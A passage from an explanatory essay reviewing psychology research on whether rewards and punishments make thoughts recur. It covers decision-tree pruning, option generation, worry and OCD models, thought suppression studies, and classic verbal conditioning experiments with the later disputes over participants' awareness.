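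The evidence for the learned pull of particular boxes is weaker than the evidence for pruning. In the 2022 data, adding this pull to the formula made it slightly better at predicting moves, but not by enough to justify the extra complexity. The best formula in the 2017 study didn't include it either.

The figure for loss aversion changed too. Once the formula allowed for pruning, the 2022 participants were estimated to respond about three times as strongly to the large gain as to the large loss, whereas the 2012 volunteers had responded more strongly to the loss. (Faulkner and colleagues write that the 2012 volunteers weren't loss-averse either, but the 2012 paper reports the figure of 1.4.) The estimates of pruning and loss aversion depend on each other. If people are assumed to often ignore what lies behind a loss, there must be another reason why they sometimes go through it, and a strong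 liking for large gains could be that reason. Faulkner and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to separate pruning from a taste for risk in their task. The finding that people stop more after large losses is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how often they stop.

Their version of the puzzle also used only the 140-pence loss, where pruning is free, so it replicated the finding that people prune but did not test whether they keep pruning when it costs them money.

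### Which options come to mind

A player in the box puzzle always has two moves to choose from, but in most of life people first have to think of something to do. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, point out that nobody does this by listing every possible action, such as standing on their head, buying seven cans of tomatoes or buying eight. They suggest that an option already carries some value when it comes to mind, perhaps because of past rewards.

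Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value*, distinguished two ways of valuing an option. One is a stored average of how good the option has been in the past, such as "steak is good". The other is a fresh estimate for the current situation, such as "steak is bad tonight because the guest is vegetarian". They proposed that the stored average determines which few options come to mind, and that people then use the fresh estimate to choose among them. They tested this in nine experiments with 3,972 people.

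In their first experiment, people imagined they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, chewy or full of seeds. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. Afterwards they listed every dish they thought of, including those they rejected at once, and rated how much they liked each dish in general and how well it suited the situation.

| | Above average in general | Above average for the situation |
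| --- | --- | --- |
| Dishes that came to mind | 66% | 49% |

A third of the dishes that came to mind were worse than average for someone with a sore mouth. But 85 per cent of the dishes people chose from their own lists were better than average for the situation. How much they liked a dish in general had no clear effect on this final choice.

People might think of the dishes they eat most often, so a further experiment also asked how often they ate each one. General liking predicted which dishes came to mind almost three times as strongly as eating frequency did. But nobody had controlled what these people had enjoyed in the past, and the dishes they remembered easily might also have seemed more likeable when they rated them.

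Morris and colleagues dealt with this problem by using the months of the year. They randomly assigned each month a value from 1 to 12 points, and participants made 132 choices between pairs of months to earn points. Participants then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The best answer is May. The researchers told participants that the earlier point values, which were unrelated to the letters, didn't matter for this question.

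High-scoring months still came to mind more often. In the first of these experiments, each extra point raised the odds by about 3 per cent, so the odds for a month worth 12 points were about 40 per cent higher than for a month worth 1. In a repeat registered in advance, they were about 26 per cent higher. Once people had thought of a month, they decided whether to choose it by its third letter, and its old points made no noticeable difference.

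Of the studies so far, this one comes closest to directly testing the claim that rewarded thoughts recur, because the researchers assigned the rewards at random and then found out which thoughts came back. The effect is small, and the method relies on people remembering what they had thought of. But faulty memory could produce this result only if it favoured the high-scoring months.

Either operant or classical conditioning could explain the result. Choosing August and earning 11 points could have reinforced the choice of August, which would be operant conditioning. The screen also showed the value of both months after every choice, so participants saw August paired with a high number even when they had picked the other month, which could have produced classical conditioning. Classical conditioning may be the better explanation, because in another version some months differed only in how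 often people had chosen them, and this had no detectable effect on what came to mind.

### Losses don't make an option disappear

Although rewards may bring a thought back, the month experiments don't support the idea that losses drive it away. In the researchers' combined data, the worst months came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, probably because extremes are easy to remember.

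A larger experiment, with 1,787 people in the final analysis, tested losses directly. Half the participants lost between 1 and 12 points for each month they picked, and had to choose the month that lost them less. High-value months again came to mind more often among people who had won points, but a month's value made no reliable difference among those who had lost points. The people who lost points had learned the values just as well, choosing the better month in 88 per cent of training trials, compared with 87 per cent for those who won points.

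Morris and colleagues offer two explanations. Perhaps people tend to think of both good options and extreme ones, and the two tendencies cancel out when the most extreme option is also the worst. Or perhaps only gains affect what comes to mind. It's also possible that the two groups didn't really differ, since the statistical evidence for a difference was weak.

None of this conflicts with pruning. A player has to think of the loss in order to stop there, and so doesn't consider what comes after it. Similarly, the taxpayer may keep thinking of the form but stop before thinking of the refund.

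### Saving time

Pruning and thinking of old favourites can both lead people to poor choices, but they may still be good ways to use limited time. Three of the four psychologists, Phillips, Morris and Cushman, made this case for letting value determine which options people consider in an earlier paper, *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning* (2018).

Morris and colleagues simulated decision-makers who each had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Carefully evaluating an action took 1 unit, carrying one out took 25, and looking up its stored value took no time. A decision-maker who evaluated every action found the best one but could act only once. One who relied on stored values alone could act 41 times, though not always well. One who used stored values to pick five promising actions and evaluated only those spent 30 units on each decision and could act 34 times.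 As long as the stored values were an imperfect guide, decision-makers earned the most when they evaluated between 2 and 12 actions.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, make a similar case for pruning. In their model, a planner thinks a few steps ahead and uses a stored value to estimate everything beyond that point. Before thinking another step ahead, the planner compares what that step might reveal with the time it would take, so a step that is unlikely to change the decision is not worth the time.

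Suppose a safe plan is worth −20. A rival plan begins with a loss of 70, and the planner guesses that the rest of it is equally likely to be worth 80 or 0. Looking further has a one in two chance of revealing that the rival plan is worth +10, which is 30 better than the safe plan, so looking further is worth 15 on average. If the first loss is 140, the rival plan is worth −60 at best, so looking further is worth nothing. If the time spent looking is worth 5, the planner should look further after the loss of 70 but not after the loss of 140, so a planner can prune a plan that begins with a large loss without any reflex.

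In simulations of the box puzzle, the model pruned more as losses grew and less when it had more working memory. Sezener and colleagues say this matches the 2012 results, in which players avoided larger losses more often. But Huys and colleagues attributed the same pattern to the size of the loss itself, with the chance of stopping unchanged. The 2012 groups were too small to show which explanation is right.

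The results for longer puzzles fit the efficiency explanation better, since a player with more to keep in mind has better reason to save effort. Players accepted the 70-pence loss in a three-move puzzle but avoided it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move one. The formula of Huys and colleagues doesn't explain this change, because it makes a choice depend only on the current box and the number of moves left, which are the same in both cases. (They show that a fixed chance of stopping can make players prefer an early loss to a later one in a particular four-move puzzle, but say this wouldn't happen in every puzzle.) Sezener and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people looked less far ahead when they had 700 milliseconds to decide than when they had 2,000, although it didn't test whether they stopped at losses.

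Two-move puzzles fit it less well. They have only four routes, so a planner can easily check them all, and the simulated players usually found the best one. Real players still often avoided a best route that contained a large loss. But the clearest example comes from the 140-pence group, whose players always had an equally good route without the loss, so avoiding it may have been a harmless preference.

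A reflex can also be efficient on average, and the stored values in both efficiency models come from past rewards. The disagreement is about what makes pruning change. Pruning could be a fixed reaction to loss, a habit that depends on how well it has worked, or a fresh judgement about whether more thought is worthwhile. An experiment could separate these by moving large gains behind the large losses, telling players about the change, giving them plenty of time, and then having them play for many sessions.

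| If pruning is ... | Just after players hear of the change | After many sessions in which pruning loses money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a fixed reaction to loss | They prune as before | They still prune |
| a habit that depends on its results | They prune as before | They gradually prune less |
| a judgement about the use of time | They prune less at once | They continue to prune less |

The 2012 study compared different groups within a single session, so it couldn't show any of these changes. The month experiments come closer to the middle column. The researchers told participants that the old points no longer mattered, but the high-scoring months came to mind anyway, so people evidently didn't set the old values aside at once. Morris and colleagues note, however, that past value is usually a good guide and that they deliberately chose a case where it wasn't. People may keep using it because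 switching it off is more trouble than the occasional errors it causes. Participants answered only one question about third letters, so the experiment can't show whether the old favourites would have faded with practice.

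## Worry, obsessions and attempts to punish a thought

In the month experiments, losing points did not make a month less likely to come to mind. Worries and obsessions are even harder to reconcile with the idea that bad feelings make thoughts recur less. They can be among the most distressing thoughts a person has, yet they may come back for years. Learning theorists have mostly tried to explain this by what follows the thought, since even a painful thought can lead to relief.

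### Fear and relief

Two-factor theory, which accounted for the taxpayer's habit of dropping the thought of the form, was originally an explanation of how animals learn to avoid danger. The American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer proposed it in the 1940s. In a typical experiment, a buzzer sounds a few seconds before a shock, and a rat can escape by running to the other half of its box. The rat comes to fear the buzzer, and running brings relief because it stops the sound. Before long the rat runs as soon as the buzzer sounds and gets no more shocks.

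Mowrer proposed that when an animal runs at the sound of a buzzer and avoids a shock, the drop in its fear reinforces the running. This would explain how animals learn to avoid a shock, even though a shock that never arrives seems unable to reinforce anything. Drops in fear do reinforce behavior, but the theory has trouble explaining why animals often go on avoiding for a very long time. Hearing the buzzer repeatedly without a shock should extinguish the fear, and the running should fade with it.

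The Rescorla-Wagner model offers a possible reason if we treat the animal's running as a second cue and add its value to the buzzer's. Suppose the buzzer has a value of −1, running has a value of 0, both have a learning rate of 0.3, and the experimenter has permanently switched off the shock.

| Trial | Buzzer, if the rat stays put | Buzzer, if the rat runs | Running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | −1 | −1 | 0 |
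| 1 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.49 | −0.58 | 0.42 |
| 3 | −0.34 | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| After many trials | 0 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

A rat that stays put eventually learns that the buzzer is harmless. If it runs instead, it credits half of its safety to running. Once that credit cancels the buzzer's remaining threat, the rat has no prediction error left to learn from. Because the learning rates are equal, the buzzer stays exactly half as frightening as it was, however many quiet trials follow. Learning theorists call this protection from extinction. It is also a mistake in credit assignment, because running no longer has anything to do with the rat's safety.

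### Obsessions and rituals

An obsession is an unwanted, distressing thought that keeps returning. People with obsessive compulsive disorder (OCD) often respond to it with a ritual, either visible, such as washing, or entirely mental. A driver who goes over a bump might think that he has hit someone, and replay the journey in his head until he feels sure that he hasn't. In two-factor terms, the thought evokes dread and the replaying relieves it, so he replays the next journey too. He never finds that he has hit anyone, and he partly credits the replaying for that.

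If this is right, the dread should fade when the person faces the thought without performing the ritual. The psychologist Victor Meyer tried this with patients in the 1960s. According to an account quoted in OCD History's *Behavior Therapy for OCD*, he drew on "flooding" treatments that had extinguished fear in animals, when other clinicians hesitated to use them on people. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* (Niczyporuk, 2025) reports that clinical guidelines now recommend exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately face what they fear, as a first-line treatment for OCD. This fits two-factor theory but doesn't prove it, because exposure also gives patients new evidence about whether their fears are true. For example, a driver who skips the replay and never hears from the police has some evidence that he didn't hit anyone.

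The theory explains why the ritual persists and why the thought stays frightening, but it explains less clearly why the thought keeps coming to mind. Roads are full of bumps, and these may be enough to remind the person of it. Relief might also reinforce the whole sequence, including the obsession that began it, but the dread arrives sooner than the relief and should make the obsession less likely to recur.

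Scott Alexander suggests another possibility in Slate Star Codex's *Going Loopy*. He guesses that the brain has a barrier against conditioning on its own inner experience, because someone who is happy to see a butterfly doesn't become happy about being happy, and so on without limit. In OCD the barrier might fail. Worrying about the obsession would then count as another instance of the obsession, which would give the person more to worry about. Alexander calls this "wild speculation". Two readers with marked anxiety, one of whom also had mild OCD, replied that they didn't get caught in such loops.

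### Worrying in words

Worry is a chain of thoughts about events that might turn out badly. People with generalised anxiety disorder (GAD) worry excessively about many parts of their lives and find it hard to stop. The American psychologist Thomas Borkovec thought that worry persists partly because it consists mostly of words. Thinking "What if I forget my speech?" may disturb the body less than vividly picturing the silent audience.

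Borkovec and Inz, in *The nature of worry in generalized anxiety disorder* (1990), sampled what went through people's minds while they relaxed and while they worried. During relaxation, people without an anxiety disorder reported mostly images, while clients with GAD reported words and images about equally. When the non-anxious people worried, they reported mostly words. After 12 sessions of therapy, the clients' balance of words and images was normal. The researchers speculated that worrying is a way to avoid emotional images and the bodily sensations that come with them.

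Borkovec and Hu (1990) tested this more directly in *The effect of worry on cardiovascular response to phobic imagery*. People who were afraid of public speaking pictured a frightening speech scene ten times. Just before each scene, one group worried, one thought about something neutral and one relaxed. The worriers' hearts reacted least, and the relaxed group's reacted most. The weaker reaction could negatively reinforce worrying, because the benefit comes within seconds. It could also maintain the fear. Borkovec and Hu note that a stronger heart reaction during exposure goes with fuller emotional processing of the feared material, so worriers may process it less fully each time they face it.

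The effect is harder to find in real situations than in imagined ones. In *Effects of worry and progressive relaxation*, 42 speech-anxious students gave five real speeches after worrying, relaxing or doing a neutral task. In all three groups, students' hearts reacted strongly and about equally to the first speech, and slowed by similar amounts over the later ones. The worriers felt more anxious than the students who had relaxed.

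In *The effects of verbal and imaginal worry on panic symptoms*, people who feared the bodily signs of anxiety repeatedly did a task that brings on those signs. Those who worried in words beforehand felt very afraid at the start and stayed afraid, although their bodily arousal fell over the repetitions. Those who relaxed beforehand felt little fear throughout. A person whose body calms down but who feels as frightened as ever probably gets no relief. By Skinner's test, the feeling wouldn't matter as long as people went on to worry more often, but these experiments measured only heart activity and fear, not how often people later worried.

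### When the feared event doesn't happen

Worry might also be reinforced when the feared disaster does not happen. In *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, LaFreniere and Newman (2020) asked 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder to write down their worries when prompted over ten days. The participants reviewed their worries online each night and tracked the outcomes for 30 days, and independent raters then coded the records. Inverse, an online magazine, reported that 91.4 per cent of the worries did not come true.

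About eleven out of every twelve worries therefore ended well. A worrier could learn from this that the world is safer than it looks, just as the rat that stays put learns that the buzzer is safer than it seemed. Or, like the rat that runs, the worrier could credit worrying for the good outcome. Some people with GAD do believe that worrying helps. *Heart Rate Variability Moderates the Association Between Beliefs About Worry* describes interviews in which they tended to say that worrying helps them plan, prepares them for the worst, or even makes the feared event less likely.

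We can't tell from the 91.4 per cent figure whether worrying helps without knowing how often things go badly when people don't worry. If the rate is the same either way, worrying achieves nothing, even though things turn out well nine times in ten. But if worrying about a deadline makes someone start work earlier, the worry may have been useful despite not coming true. People with GAD seldom try not worrying for comparison, so they are unlikely to find out by trial and error.

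Delay is also a problem for this explanation. A medical result may arrive weeks after the worrying began, which is much too late by Thorndike's standard. Borkovec's dampening doesn't have this problem. The delayed outcome could still matter if it strengthens the belief that worrying helps, and that belief then leads the person to worry on purpose. But that would be a different process from the automatic strengthening of whatever came just before the relief.

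### Staying low to avoid a fall

In 2011, Michelle Newman and Sandra Llera proposed nearly the reverse of Borkovec's explanation. In their contrast avoidance model, people worry because it makes them feel bad. People with GAD are especially sensitive to sudden surges of negative emotion, and they avoid these surges by staying upset.

For example, suppose bad news takes everyone to 8 on a distress scale from 0 to 10. A relaxed person who starts at 2 rises by 6, while a worrier who starts at 6 rises by only 2. The worrier avoids the sharp increase but reaches the same peak, and was more distressed before the news. A researcher who measured only the increase might conclude that worry had dampened the reaction.

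Llera and Newman (2014), in *Rethinking the role of worry in generalized anxiety disorder*, pointed out that earlier studies had compared the reaction to a stressor with the worry period just before it. They set out to follow people's distress from its starting level, through the worrying, to the stressor, which nobody had done, and presented their results as support for the contrast avoidance model. The review *Worry and generalized anxiety disorder* likewise concludes from the wider evidence that worry brings on negative feeling and keeps it going, which leaves less room for a sharp increase.

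Plenty of evidence indicates that worry feels bad. *Worry and Positive Episodes in the Daily Lives of Individuals* cites a meta-analysis of 138 studies that found a correlation of 0.55 between worry and negative feeling. A correlation can't show which causes which, but in a few experiments people with generalized anxiety disorder became more anxious and depressed when researchers made them worry. This counts against the idea that worrying itself is soothing.

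Borkovec and Hu's heart data are harder for the model to explain. The three groups' heart rates did not differ while they were thinking, so the worriers' smaller reaction can't result from a higher starting point. But there was no dampening during the real speeches. The findings suggest that worry can blunt the body's reaction to an imagined scene, while its effect on felt emotion looks more like a raised starting level, and both effects could occur in the same person.

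Contrast avoidance also needs an explanation of how the habit of worrying is learned. An avoided jolt, like an avoided shock, is not an event that could reinforce the habit, and if most worries never come true, worrying rarely prevents a jolt anyway. *Validation of the Chinese version of the Contrast Avoidance Questionnaires* (2026) lists discomfort with lasting positive states among the model's main tenets, and this discomfort may explain the learning. If relaxing makes someone feel exposed, worrying ends that feeling at once, and the relief could reinforce the worrying.

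More experiments and daily-life studies have examined the model since 2011, and researchers can now use the questionnaires to ask people directly whether they worry to avoid emotional shifts. The answers can show what people believe about their worrying but, as Skinner warned, they can't show what reinforces it.

Some of the recurrence may not need reinforcement. *Engaging in imagery versus verbal processing of worry* cites earlier work in which high worriers who had just been instructed to worry had more negative thoughts intrude during a later attention task than non-worriers did. In *Worrying Affects Associative Fear Learning*, a period of worrying made people startle more at a cue they had learned to fear. The effect was brief and didn't appear in skin conductance, a common measure of arousal. If this effect holds up, worrying renews the learned fear that triggered it.

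### Shocks for obsessive thoughts

If relief can maintain an unpleasant thought, a therapist might try to outweigh that relief by punishing the thought. Kenny, Solyom and Solyom (1973), in *Faradic disruption of obsessive ideation in the treatment of obsessive neurosis*, gave electric shocks to five patients with chronic obsessions when they produced their obsessive phrases or mental images. Three improved greatly and one moderately. The fifth developed psychotic delusions when her obsessions went away. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell what the shocks contributed.

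In a master's thesis, *A controlled study of Faradic disruption of obsessive ideation*, Kenny (1974) added a waiting list. (Kenny, Mowbray and Lalani published a journal article with the same title in 1978.) Six patients had 30 sessions over three months while four others waited. Kenny could only partly match the two groups. He used patients' and psychiatrists' ratings and two questionnaires, but his main measure was how long a patient took to form the obsessive image on command.

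The treated patients took much longer to form the images that had been paired with shocks. Their target symptoms improved, but their general anxiety did not change. Of the seven patients who eventually completed treatment, six improved considerably and one did not improve. The improvement mostly lasted over a typical follow-up of three months, although one patient relapsed somewhat.

Ten patients are too few to settle much, and the design does not rule out other explanations. The people on the waiting list had no sessions with a therapist, so the therapist's attention and the hope of improving could account for part of the difference. The treated patients also called up the dreaded image repeatedly over 30 sessions, which resembles exposure therapy. To test whether punishment caused the improvement, Kenny would have needed one group that formed the images just as often without shocks and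 another that received the same shocks at unrelated moments.

The main measure, the delay in forming an image on request, is also a poor guide to how often an obsession occurs at home. Someone who has received shocks for forming an image has good reason to hesitate when a therapist asks for it again. The shocks punished forming the image on request, whereas obsessions occur involuntarily. The symptom ratings are more relevant, but they depend on what patients noticed and chose to report.

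Thought stopping is a milder technique from the same period. The therapist shouts "Stop!" when the patient signals that the obsession has begun, and the patient later learns to give the command silently. The shout might punish the thought, but it also interrupts it. If the dread then eases, the relief would reinforce the interrupting, as it did when the taxpayer turned to thoughts of lunch. In a trial published in 1973, Stern, Lipsedge and Marks had patients practise stopping both obsessive and neutral thoughts. Practising on the obsessive thoughts had no clear advantage over practising on the neutral ones, which counts against the idea that the technique works by punishing the particular thought. But the trial was small enough to miss a real difference.

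### The white bear

Many psychologists came to believe that pushing a thought away makes it return more often. This belief comes largely from an experiment that Daniel Wegner and his colleagues published in 1987, inspired by Dostoevsky's remark about trying not to think of a polar bear. In the standard version, which Niczyporuk describes, people spend several minutes thinking and signal whenever a white bear comes to mind. One group first has to suppress the thought. Later, both groups may think about anything they like, and the group that suppressed the thought often reports it more frequently. Psychologists call this the rebound effect.

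People who try not to think of the bear usually report fewer bear thoughts while they are trying than people who don't try. The reverse seems to happen mainly when they also have another demanding mental task. This differs from Alexander's description of the experiment in his essay on loops, where he says that the bear was "pretty much all they could think of" while people were trying to avoid it.

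The later rebound is less certain than its fame suggests. Three meta-analyses found a small to medium effect on average, but the difference was reversed in 18 per cent of the cases in one and 46 per cent in another. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and when Wang and colleagues corrected for signs of this in their meta-analysis, the rebound was no longer statistically significant. The reduction during suppression remained significant after the same correction.

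Wegner explained the rebound with two processes. People make an effort to find other things to think about, while a second process, which takes little effort, checks whether the thought of the bear has returned. This checking keeps the bear easy to bring to mind, so thoughts of it return when the effort stops. A rival explanation is that people notice they still think about the bear despite their efforts and conclude that they must want to think about it. Neither explanation requires the thought to have had any pleasant or unpleasant consequence.

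Questionnaire studies give less support than they first seemed to for the idea that suppression is harmful. People who score high on Wegner's White Bear Suppression Inventory also have more symptoms of depression, anxiety and OCD, but some of its items measure whether unwanted thoughts intrude rather than whether the person tries to suppress them. People who have more unwanted thoughts also have more occasions to suppress them, and when researchers separate the two kinds of item, the intrusion items generally account for the link with symptoms.

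### Practising not to imagine a fear

The psychologist Michael Anderson and his colleagues study suppression with a different task. People learn pairs of words, then see the first word of some pairs and either recall the second or keep it out of mind. On a surprise test, they remember the suppressed words less well than words from pairs they weren't shown in between. Niczyporuk reports that two meta-analyses found this effect to be small to moderate in healthy people. One of them found no significant effect among people with psychological disorders or milder symptoms.

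Mamat and Anderson (2023), in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts*, applied the method to people's own fears. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 120 adults from 16 countries listed events they dreaded, events they hoped for and routine events, each with a reminder word. Over three days, 61 of them practised suppressing fears and 59 practised suppressing neutral events. They looked at each reminder 36 times, for four seconds each time, and tried to block any thought or image of the event.

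Immediately afterwards, participants recalled fewer details of the suppressed events than of similar events they had not practised suppressing, and they found the suppressed events less vivid. Rebound was rare, and only one of the 120 participants recalled more details of the suppressed events than before the training. Six of the 61 people who suppressed fears found them more vivid afterwards, but five reported the same for fears they had not suppressed.

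On a combined measure of mental health, the group that suppressed fears improved more than the group that suppressed neutral events, although the difference only just reached statistical significance (P = 0.045). After three months, the groups no longer differed on this measure, and the suppressed fears were no longer harder to recall than the others. People who had suppressed fears were still less depressed than before the training, and those who were more anxious at the start tended to benefit more. However, participants knew what they were suppressing, and those who suppressed neutral events may have expected less benefit.

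After three months, 82 per cent said they had gone on suppressing the fears they had trained on, although nobody had told them to. Relief may have reinforced the habit, but they had also just found out, many to their surprise, that they could suppress these fears.

### Why suppression isn't punishment

Suppressing a thought means trying to stop it or keep it out, whereas punishment is a consequence that follows the thought. For example, someone who remembers an embarrassing remark might suppress the memory by turning back to their work, or try to punish it by calling themselves pathetic for remembering it. Niczyporuk therefore excludes self-punishment for intrusive thoughts from the definition of suppression.

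Scolding oneself for a memory and suppressing it could have different effects. A scolding adds an unpleasant event after the memory, so by classical conditioning the memory may become more distressing. Like CFAR's junior executive, the person may also learn not to notice the thought. Suppression adds no such event. In Anderson's account, the front of the brain sends a signal that reduces activity in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and the memory becomes harder to retrieve. The white bear experiments and Mamat and Anderson's study both tested suppression, so neither shows whether punishing a thought works.

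Their training also differed from the kind of avoidance that keeps a fear going. People in an ugh field avoid the reminder, but these participants had to look at it and recognise the feared event before blocking further thoughts about it. Nothing bad happened when they did. Mamat and Anderson think the method combines forgetting with extinction. No group saw reminders of their fears equally often without suppressing them, so the study can't separate the benefit of suppression from the benefit of seeing each reminder 36 times in safety.

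## Rewarding words and brain activity without saying what is rewarded

The people who practised suppressing their fears knew which thoughts they were training, so they could cooperate. Under Thorndike's law, a reward strengthens whatever came just before it, whether or not the learner cooperates. To test this in people, researchers have rewarded a kind of word, or a pattern of brain activity, without saying what earned the reward. But people who receive unexplained rewards start guessing at the reason, and the guess may then change what they do.

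### Murmuring at plurals

The best-known attempt is Greenspoon's *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds* (1955). According to Maxwell's *The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness* (1970), Greenspoon asked 75 students simply to "say words" in a fifty-minute session. He murmured "mmm-hmm" or "huh-uh" to some students after every plural noun, and to others after every word that wasn't a plural noun. A control group heard neither sound.

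| | Sound follows plural nouns | Sound follows all other words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Mmm-hmm" | They become more frequent | They become more frequent |
| "Huh-uh" | They become less frequent | They become more frequent |

So "huh-uh" punished plural nouns but reinforced other words. EBSCO's *Verbal Conditioning* reports that students who heard "mmm-hmm" after plurals said more than twice as many. Greenspoon asked everyone four questions at the end. He left out of the analysis the ten students who had noticed the connection between their words and the sound, and he treated the others as unaware of it.

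Charles Spielberger and Douglas DeNike later noticed that plurals had declined during the session in both the rewarded group and the control group, so the rewarded students may simply have used more plurals to begin with. They repeated the experiment in 1962 with 32 men, matching the groups on how many plurals they said before any murmuring. None of the men could state the rule, and once the researchers set aside those whose guesses were partly right, the murmur made no difference.

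Unlike food given to a hungry pigeon, the murmur also has to be interpreted, and people interpret it differently. George Mandler and William Kaplan found in 1956 that "mmm-hmm" had little effect on their participants as a whole. Those who thought it meant they were saying the right sort of words said more plurals, while those who thought it meant they were going wrong said fewer.

Other researchers had more success. In *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, psychology students tried the method on fellow students, mostly in their living quarters, and plurals increased in 13 of 14 people, typically by about 95 per cent. Silently writing a word down worked about as well as murmuring. Adverbs were harder to increase because nine of 16 people never said one, leaving the experimenter nothing to reward. But in *The operant conditioning of human motor behavior*, Verplanck reports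 that when his class tried to reproduce the effect in another year, most of the students failed with everyone they tested.

### A wrong guess that works

The students in the successful experiments also rewarded words to do with travel or with living things. Thirteen of 15 people noticed the murmurs, but ten of those 13 couldn't say which words had prompted them. Five of the ten named a narrower or overlapping group instead, such as "geographic locations" when the experimenter was rewarding travel words. By a strict test these people were unaware of the rule, but saying the names of geographic locations would often have drawn murmurs anyway.

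The American psychologist Don Dulany argued that Greenspoon's result came about in the same way. According to Dixon's *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning* (1966), Dulany repeated the experiment in 1961 and questioned people more closely. None mentioned plural nouns, but 34 thought the experimenter was studying how one word led them to another, and 11 of these thought a murmur meant they had stayed in the same category. Those 11 showed a strong increase in plurals, and people with only the general idea showed a moderate one. People with neither idea said no more plurals than the control group.

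The following invented list shows how the guess could work. The speaker's rule is to stay with a category after a murmur and switch to another after a silence.

| Word | Experimenter | What the speaker does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| window | silence | changes category |
| carpet | silence | changes category |
| apples | "mmm-hmm" | stays with fruit |
| pears | "mmm-hmm" | stays with fruit |
| plums | "mmm-hmm" | stays with fruit |
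| cherries | "mmm-hmm" | stays with fruit |
| melon | silence | changes category |
| river | silence | changes category |
| boats | "mmm-hmm" | stays with vessels |
| canoes | "mmm-hmm" | stays with vessels |
| ferries | "mmm-hmm" | stays with vessels |
| raft | silence | changes category |

The speaker stays with a category seven times and earns a murmur on five of them, so the guess seems to be working. Staying with a category also produces plurals, because someone who has just said "apples" is more likely to say "pears" than "pear". One of the first three words is a plural, compared with six of the last nine. The experimenter sees plurals becoming more frequent, but they are a by-product of the habit that the murmurs have strengthened, which is staying with whatever earned the last murmur.

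Dulany checked that people do speak this way. In a word-association test without murmurs, people who were continuing a series answered one plural with another more often than people who were changing categories.

Strengthening plurals themselves would produce a different list from strengthening the guess, although a simple count of plurals can't distinguish the two. If the murmur strengthened plurals directly, a murmur after "apples" should make "chairs" more likely as well as "pears", and the speaker should open new categories with plurals more often as the session goes on. If it strengthened the guess, plurals should come in runs of related things, and the first word of a new category should be a plural no more often at the end of the session than at the beginning.

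### Guesses as behaviour

Behaviourists didn't deny that people make guesses. In a 1963 reply that Dixon quotes, Greenspoon argued that some of a person's words act as cues for others. On this view, "apples" prompts "pears" by ordinary learning, and people who later describe the pattern are only reporting it. Verplanck went further in *Unaware of where's awareness*, where he treated the stated guess as another behaviour that rewards can strengthen and set out to reward it separately from the action it was supposed to guide.

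He and Stuart Oskamp gave college students 110 picture cards to sort into two piles. Cards with one main object belonged on the right, and cards with several belonged on the left. In two of the groups, students had to say what rule they were following before they placed each card. One group heard "Right" for saying the correct rule, wherever they put the card. The other heard it for putting the card in the correct pile, whatever rule they had stated. After ten correct responses in a row, the experimenters started saying "Wrong" to four out of every ten correct responses as well as to all the incorrect ones. The later trials came out like this:

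| What earned "Right" | Trials with the correct rule or an equivalent | Trials with the card in the correct pile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stating the rule | 94.2% | 76.8% |
| Placing the card | 48.4% | 71.8% |

Verplanck concluded that reward strengthens whichever behaviour it follows, and that the rule only partly controls which pile a person chooses. The second row doesn't support this conclusion. Someone with a wrong rule still has about an even chance of choosing the right pile. Adding half of the remaining 51.6 per cent to the 48.4 per cent gives 74.2 per cent, slightly more than the students achieved. Luck can therefore explain the gap even if the students always followed their rules. Dixon also reports that Dulany showed in 1963 that Verplanck's finding was a statistical artifact.

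Luck can't explain the first row, where students often stated the correct rule and then put the card in the wrong pile. But they had little reason to be careful, since "Right" didn't depend on the pile. It's also partly a matter of opinion whether a dog with a ball counts as one main object or two.

Another of Verplanck's experiments is more informative about thoughts. Groups of five people marked each picture in a series as a plus or a minus and tried to discover the rule, although there was none. The experimenters said "Right" or "Wrong" on a schedule fixed in advance, and after the seventh picture they nearly always said "Right". All 25 people became certain that they had found the rule, for example that pictures with animals were pluses. Those who marked their confidence as instructed typically thought they knew the rule after four "Rights" in a row and were certain after five more. A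 single "Wrong" seldom changed their minds.

A psychologist who took part in a similar experiment had to say what the words in a list had in common. The answer "container" fit "barrel" and was confirmed several times. When "cigarette" and "wheel" came up, the psychologist explained that they contained air, and that a clock face contained time.

In both cases the rewards seem to have strengthened a private guess, even though the guess was wrong. This is close to what the popular claim about thoughts predicts. But hearing "Right" nine times in a row is also evidence for the guess, and a person could become certain by reasoning from that evidence. The month experiments avoided this problem because the researchers told people that the old points were irrelevant to the new question.

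### Noticing the rule and following it

If the people who can state the rule are also the ones who improve, noticing the rule may have caused the improvement, or they may have improved first and then noticed what they had been saying. Verplanck had evidence that the second can happen. He gave 36 high-school students a list of red things, such as blood and a stop-light, and asked only for the words that each item brought to mind. When he later asked what the list had in common, 13 answered with accidents, injury or death, which matched the associations they had produced most often.

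How thoroughly researchers question people also affects how many seem unaware. In 1961 Saul Levin had people make up sentences and said "good" when a sentence began with "I" or "we". Four questions afterwards identified only three of 60 people as aware of the rule, so the other 57 seemed to show learning without awareness. When Levin asked 15 more questions, another 16 people turned out to be aware, and they accounted for most of the learning. The rest did no better than the control group. But the questions in a long interview may help people work out the rule.

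DeNike tried to get round this in 1964 by having people write down their thoughts about the experiment while it was going on. He rewarded words that refer to people, such as "mother" or "plumber", which are easier to recognise as a group than plurals. Only those who wrote down the correct rule improved. When he lined up their records by the block of words in which each person first wrote down the rule, performance was flat before that block and rose in it. This is good evidence against a long period of unnoticed learning, but it can't show what happened within the block. Maxwell reports that DeNike allowed that a small early improvement might help people notice the rule, which would then produce the rest of the improvement.

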